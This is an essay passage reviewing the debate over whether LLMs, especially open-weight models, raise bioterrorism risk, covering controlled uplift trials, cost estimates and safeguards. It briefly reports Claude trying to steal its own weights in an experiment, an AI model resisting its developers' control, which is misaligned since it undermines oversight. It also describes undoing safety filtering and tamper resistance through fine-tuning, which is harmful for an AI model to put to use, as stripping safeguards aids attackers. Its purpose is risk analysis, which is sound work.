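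1a3orn admitted that they should have paid more attention to the distinction between present and future models, but thought GovAI had been inconsistent about it. Read literally, the footnote makes the recommendation almost impossible to disagree with, since nobody thinks a developer should release a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. But elsewhere in the paper, GovAI called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose "specific extreme risks", and proposed actions for government to start soon. Another commenter complained that one of the SecureBio researchers had just claimed that releasing Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth.

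Some of the confusion was therefore the fault of people who wanted restrictions. The experiments needed control groups to show that the danger had already arrived. If the danger would come only from future models, experiments on present ones were weak evidence for it, and the case for restrictions rested on a forecast.

a_g handled this better than most. They conceded that a control group with Google would have made the Llama 2 study substantially more rigorous, and that the team had considered one and decided against it. They agreed that the study did not establish that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But they held to the main point, which was about future models, and described LLMs as cheap experts that could tutor a beginner. They asked whether people who expected no help for terrorists would also bet that LLMs would have roughly zero effect on drug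 development or biology over the next three to ten years.

1a3orn didn't take the bet. They expected LLMs to speed up laboratory work in a generic way, as Excel does, and thought the world would probably be better off if ordinary research and terrorist research both went 40% faster. They mostly did not expect big breakthroughs from LLMs. That forecast has aged badly, and it was a weak basis for the argument. A commenter who supported open models had already warned that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" would eventually be a losing argument, because AI was becoming useful for nearly everything. The commenter asked instead whether AI helped weapons makers more than it helped everyone else. Another commenter thought the better question was whether it helped attackers more than defenders.

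People on the other side of the argument also made bad forecasts. One participant thought it quite possible that the United States would ban open models above the level of GPT-4 within two years because of biological risk, but it did not.

### Anthrax or a pandemic

1a3orn wrote that if open AI sped up the cure for several cancers, it could easily be worth a hundred attacks like the anthrax letters of 2001. Several commenters thought this was the wrong comparison because anthrax, unlike a pandemic pathogen, doesn't spread from person to person. One said Covid-19 was a better guide to the possible damage and that people in biosecurity feared billions of deaths, though the commenter wasn't sure they were right.

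1a3orn replied that the researchers had used anthrax as an example themselves. They had, but the calculation is still misleading. A hundred attacks like those of 2001 would kill about 500 people. Covid-19 has caused more than seven million reported deaths, so even an extra one-in-ten-thousand chance of a comparable pandemic would mean about 700 deaths on average. The trade might still be worth making for a cure for cancer, but the anthrax figure makes it look much easier to justify than it is.

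1a3orn's second reply was better. The commenter believed that Covid-19 had probably escaped from a laboratory, which remains disputed. 1a3orn said that, as far as they knew, the research in question had needed money, equipment and time more than rare knowledge, so an LLM would not have removed the obstacle. They agreed that if LLMs contributed substantially to a risk on that scale, this would be part of a good argument for a ban. In the same exchange, they also accepted that an AI able to help cure cancer would be more likely to help a terrorist, because so much of biology is dual-use.

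### Evidence too dangerous to publish

A SecureBio employee agreed that none of the papers showed that current LLMs increased the risk, but thought 1a3orn had ignored why the public evidence was so thin. Biosecurity researchers often know things that they believe would help an attacker if published, so their views rest partly on information they can't share. The employee admitted that researchers can misunderstand secret examples, and that secrecy makes these mistakes hard to catch.

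1a3orn thought that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret information had to be "absolutely above reproach". 1a3orn wanted it to explain how it thought an attack would happen and how much an LLM would add, say in advance what would change its mind, and pay trusted critics to work with it. The employee liked these suggestions but doubted that basing laws on secret information was so extraordinary, since laws about spying and nuclear secrets often depend on what intelligence agencies know.

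Secrecy doesn't explain the missing control group. Researchers have good reason to leave out the details of an attack, but they could report how many items on a hidden checklist each group found without revealing the items. a_g said a control experiment might still be possible, because the team had withheld most of the details.

### Who paid for the research

The most inflammatory part of the audit concerned money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving. It had supported most of the organisations in the chain of citations. By 1a3orn's count, it had given at least $5 million to GovAI, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the student exercise's authors worked. The overview paper's author had received $77,000.

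1a3orn offered two explanations. In the first, the funder was curious about the risk, paid for experiments that happened to lack control groups, and then saw other grantees overstate the results. In the second, the funder "got what they paid for", which was research just good enough to cite in the footnotes of a paper calling for a ban. 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie in between.

A commenter who had worked at one of Open Philanthropy's grantees for a year and a half said that grantees chose their own topics, and could recall only one case in which the funder had proposed a project. james smith 4 pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk and that controlling access to it would not help much. It had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where the person who wrote 1a3orn's favourite counter-evidence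 worked. Another commenter suggested that the funder had thought the risk likely from the start and paid for early tests to be ready for better models. 1a3orn called this a reasonable middle position.

The replies largely answer the charge that Open Philanthropy ordered its results. They don't rule out a subtler bias, because a funder can shape a field by choosing people who already share its worries and then leaving them alone. A study by RAND, an American research organisation, also counts against the charge. It compared teams using an LLM and the internet with teams using only the internet, with up to 80 hours of work for each member. 1a3orn distrusted the study while RAND was preparing it, partly because Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15 million and RAND's president sat on a trust that helps govern Anthropic. 1a3orn also objected that the teams could not use printed material, so an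 LLM trained on textbooks would stand in for a textbook and look more useful than it was. RAND nevertheless reported in 2024 that access to the LLM had no measurable effect.

### How later reviewers judged the 2023 studies

Most people who argued with 1a3orn about policy accepted the criticism of the experiments. Leong thought the evidence was good enough to act on for now, but he agreed that a control group was vital. He was more troubled that the researchers had not included a limitations section suggesting a follow-up study with a control group. Another commenter thought "more advocacy than science" was a slight exaggeration, but rejected the charge that the policy paper "vastly misrepresents" the evidence.

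At least one later academic review reached a similar conclusion. The reviewers found that research on LLMs and specialised biological tools was often speculative or weak in method and transparency. They concluded that the available literature did not indicate an immediate risk from the models of the time, and called for more rigorous research on future models.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. They argue that safety assessments wrongly assume an attacker needs hands-on skills that nobody can put into words. If they are right, LLMs can help with more of the work than 1a3orn supposed. But a good manual can also describe a procedure accurately, so showing that a chatbot can do so does more to answer the blocker principle than the substitution principle.

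GovAI has also taken up the question that 1a3orn accused it of skipping, which is how to estimate the danger a model adds from what it can do. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the centre, discusses how to convert the results of capability tests into estimates of risk.

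## The case for holding back some weights, and what the evidence now shows

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made the most careful recent case that publishing some weights would kill people, though he doesn't think this justifies campaigning against publication. He wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* in 2025, soon after Anthropic released its closed model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt uses the ability to give such help as his threshold and considers biology the main danger. He asks what would happen if developers published the weights of models above that threshold.

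### Expected deaths and what might outweigh them

Greenblatt estimates that such models would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, compared with a world in which they are all closed and have good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19. He puts Covid's toll at 30 million, presumably including deaths missing from the official count of seven million, and thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would average only 30,000 deaths a year, so his estimate of 100,000 requires either an increase nearer 0.3 points or some pandemics much worse than Covid. Greenblatt believes that experts would give similar estimates, but he is very uncertain about his own because it depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One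 well-publicised attack might also inspire others, as mass shootings do.

If each life is worth $1 million to $10 million, the deaths would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights are that large.

Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that publishing is probably worth it, partly because open models help outside researchers learn to control AI, as 1a3orn also argues. He says open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI takes over from humans, and he expects AI to kill about 20% of humanity on average across all outcomes. That is about 1.6 billion deaths, so a year of open release would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced the total by one part in 16,000. If someone thought the danger was 300 times smaller, release would have to reduce it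 by about 2%, and they might well prefer to keep the weights closed. Greenblatt also admits that open models could increase the larger risk by helping outsiders build more capable AI.

He calls release "a large tax in blood" and won't campaign for it. But he thinks people who worry most about an AI takeover shouldn't campaign against it either, because they would be starting a draining political fight over something that probably helps them. He would rather press companies to keep their safety promises. His view would change once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half or survive and spread without human help. It would probably also change once they could greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons.

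One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models of the time and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is right, developers could publish small models, which become dangerous later than large ones, and keep the large ones closed with little loss to safety research. Greenblatt agreed that the research benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to move to bigger models. Another reader pointed out that terrorists already have many ways to cause enormous damage without biological weapons and rarely use them. Greenblatt accepted that there are few potential bioterrorists, but his estimate requires only an occasional competent attempt.

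A milder proposal would delay publication. One Twitter user, in a thread reposted on the EA Forum, favours open source by default and thinks people easily become too frightened of terrorism. The user worries more about a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions, and about attack outpacing defence in the long run, because human bodies will stay vulnerable even if infrastructure is well protected. The user would like open models to stay a year or two behind the best closed ones. If open models seemed likely to catch up, the user would require a period of "responsible disclosure", in which defenders could use the new model first.

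The idea came from Sam Marks, but the thread's writer wants a fixed period so that bureaucracy and lobbying can't prolong it. A deadline gives a regulator less discretion than a licence does, which partly addresses 1a3orn's fear of rules that only tighten, but not Kaufman's objection that pandemic defences take far longer to build than software fixes.

### Does an LLM help more than the internet?

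In 2023, 1a3orn complained that nobody had compared people using an LLM with people using only the internet. Researchers have since run many such studies, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing their results directly, because some tested written answers and others tested laboratory work.

#### Tests and plans

LLMs, including ones anyone can download, now easily beat specialists on written biology tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and 12 other open models. Beam got 52% of the questions on a virology test completely right, compared with 21.1% for human experts. On a test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored at least 48%, while the typical expert scored below 31%.

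Novices gain from this knowledge when they work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested 57 biology novices. Ten without a scientific background did the written tests, and 47 with scientific and programming experience typically did one long coding task each. Accuracy was about 5% without an LLM and 17% with one, and a statistical model estimated a roughly fourfold improvement. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* objects that 17% is still low and that participants did no laboratory work. Both points are fair, but the result meets 1a3orn's substitution principle for this kind of task.

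Results from trials that ask people to plan an attack have changed more over time. In 2024, OpenAI compared 50 experts and 50 students with and without GPT-4 and found at most a mild benefit, not statistically significant. RAND's trial that year found no effect. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes later trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that plans made with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those made without it, and plans made with the weaker Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

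People with training benefit too. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of the closed model Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 out of 1 with an LLM and 0.37 with only the internet, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. So at least one controlled study of planning has now found a benefit, unlike those in 2024.

Evidence about open models is thinner. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a laboratory plan. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, which was most of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The zeros suggest that most novices would make no progress, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it can't measure how much the models help beyond what the internet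 provides. 1a3orn found the same gap in the 2023 studies. The one high score is also more worrying than the averages suggest, because an attack needs only one capable person.

Reflection AI judged the danger from Beam partly by comparing it with other open models. That standard makes a release look harmless whenever a similar model is already public, so a long series of such releases could cross Greenblatt's threshold without any developer finding that its own model made a difference. 1a3orn's substitution principle has the same weakness if "other sources" includes recently released open models.

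#### Work in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial gives 1a3orn more support. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on producing a virus, without being taught the procedures. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The LLMs ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

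Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The LLM group did somewhat better on individual steps, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

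The null result isn't very firm, because so few people finished. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains, one or two lucky participants could have changed the outcome. The figures are compatible with an LLM multiplying a novice's chance of finishing by anything from a quarter to 2.6. For a typical task of this kind, Hong and colleagues estimate a 1.4-fold improvement, again with wide uncertainty. Mid-2025 LLMs probably didn't make a large difference, but they may have made a modest one.

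*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that weakens the result further. In one task, 56 members of the LLM group had asked for the correct materials but only 12 finished, which suggested that the rest lacked practical skill. But their notebooks showed that many had also asked for wrong materials and then used those, and their conversations showed that the LLMs had often given them bad advice. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the lab work itself may have been 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

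Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and they think future trials could find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable but untested. The 29 may also have been the most able participants, in which case the others might have failed in the lab even with perfect advice.

Laboratory evidence will probably always be somewhat out of date. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Earlier trials were tiny. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well at its fairly basic tasks, with or without Claude. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many people believe.

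Brent and McKelvey support that view with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case suggests that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work. But he did it in 2011, years before he could have asked an LLM for help, so the case also illustrates the substitution problem.

Novices may be the wrong people to study, because most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about sophisticated attackers, such as a disgruntled virologist. People with that kind of training can ask better questions and notice bad answers, but the large trial didn't include them. However, American universities produce nearly 10,000 biology PhDs a year and biological attacks remain extremely rare, so people with the skill seldom use it this way. Amodei fears that LLMs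 will give the skill to people who already want to carry out an attack.

The pattern in computer hacking is similar. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, half of whom had AI tools. Most differences in completion rates for whole attacks were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Half of the AI users met refusals, which slowed them down. An open model with its refusals removed wouldn't have slowed them this way, so trials of closed models with working safeguards may understate what open ones can do.

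### Are LLMs only compressed information?

1a3orn's doubts about uplift rested partly on their 2023 view that LLMs were compressed copies of existing information and could not replace even a junior software engineer.

LLMs have since done things that nobody could have looked up. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, which experts had not managed to do in two years of review. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The comparison with junior programmers is also out of date. In a 2026 GovAI experiment, an AI engineer with no background in biology left most of a demanding machine-learning project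 to the coding agent Claude Code and finished it in a weekend.

Biology may be harder for LLMs than cryptography. A model can check an attack on a signature scheme with mathematics and a computer, but somebody usually has to test a biological design in a laboratory to find out whether it works. Some reports of invention in biology also look weaker on inspection. One team used an AI model trained on genetic sequences to produce what it called novel bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) argues that the model mostly repeated what it had learned, like a model trained on 134 copies of a famous poem that produces a slightly altered version when given the opening lines. This is close to 1a3orn's description of LLMs, although a genetic model isn't an LLM and eukaryote expects real novelty to come.

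Some of 1a3orn's conclusions depended on the old description. 1a3orn thought good users would easily outweigh bad ones because LLMs "mostly raise the floor of competence rather than generate new information". If a model can find new weaknesses, a single attacker may gain something nobody has prepared a defence against, even though good users still outnumber bad ones. There is also much less reason now to doubt, as 1a3orn did, that an LLM could carry out a long series of steps towards a harmful goal. Even the substitution principle becomes easier to satisfy, because no other source contains a discovery the model has just made.

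The arguments about competition and research access don't depend on the premise, and neither does the point that the 2023 experiments lacked control groups. An LLM that makes discoveries is also more useful to defenders. In the work on HAWK, for example, the weakness was found before anyone had deployed the scheme.

1a3orn doesn't appear to have published a revised view of biological risk or of what LLMs can do. In a later EA Forum comment on a different subject, they still objected to how people present evidence. Someone had called it a clear warning sign that Claude tried to steal its own weights in an experiment. 1a3orn complained that this left out the set-up, in which researchers had trained the model to be good and then told it they would retrain it to be bad.

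### Can developers make open models safe to release?

If the best closed models are becoming dangerous, open ones will probably follow. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects the six-month gap between them to last. He finds it reassuring, at least about an AI takeover, because it would give the companies with the best models time to warn everyone and prepare. But six months is shorter than the year or two asked for in the Twitter thread, and much shorter than a large laboratory trial takes. If the gap stays the same, people will be able to download a model as capable as the one being tested before the researchers have their results.

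Developers could use the time to make open models safer, but most have done little about biological risks. Reflection AI tested 13 open models on 398 high-risk biological requests that a model should refuse. Muse Glimmer refused the most, at 77.1%, followed by Beam at 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%, even though no one had tried to remove their safeguards.

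Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, and 1a3orn was sympathetic to the idea in 2023. The Deep Ignorance project tested it on LLMs with 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards. The researchers removed text related to biological threats before training. *The Open-Weight Problem*, from The Counterfactual, reports that the resulting models did little better than chance on questions about the subject. The models also resisted a good deal of later fine-tuning on the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or let them search for it, so filtering is much less effective against an attacker who already has the right documents.

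Filtering is also easier to undo than it was in 2023. In a weekend experiment, GovAI tried to restore what the developers of an open biological model had deliberately left out, and partly succeeded for about $760. Claude Code never refused to help with the work. The model improved on the new training material, but its gain on similar material it hadn't seen was not statistically significant. GovAI considered the result safe to publish because better models for the purpose were already public.

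Greenblatt expects filtering or a similar method to cut the risk from open LLMs by a factor of perhaps two or three, and thinks developers should do at least that. Reflection AI filtered duplicates, personal information and sexual content out of Beam's training data, but put off filters for particular dangers until future models. Beam then scored highest of the 13 models on the test about human pathogens. So the safeguard that 1a3orn found most acceptable is available, but a new and well-funded open developer chose not to use it.

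Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. But an attacker who has the weights can keep retraining the model until the safeguard fails, as *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* explains. Qi and colleagues showed in 2025 that small changes to the retraining settings defeated two well-known methods. Removing safeguards this way still takes technical skill, but GovAI expects coding agents to automate the work soon.

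Greenblatt and GovAI therefore put more weight on controls outside the model, above all on requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers. Greenblatt thinks strict checks could remove most of the risk from models at his threshold, though not from models that can help invent new weapons. In early 2026, Transformer reported that no American law required such checks and that two senators had just introduced a bill to make them mandatory.
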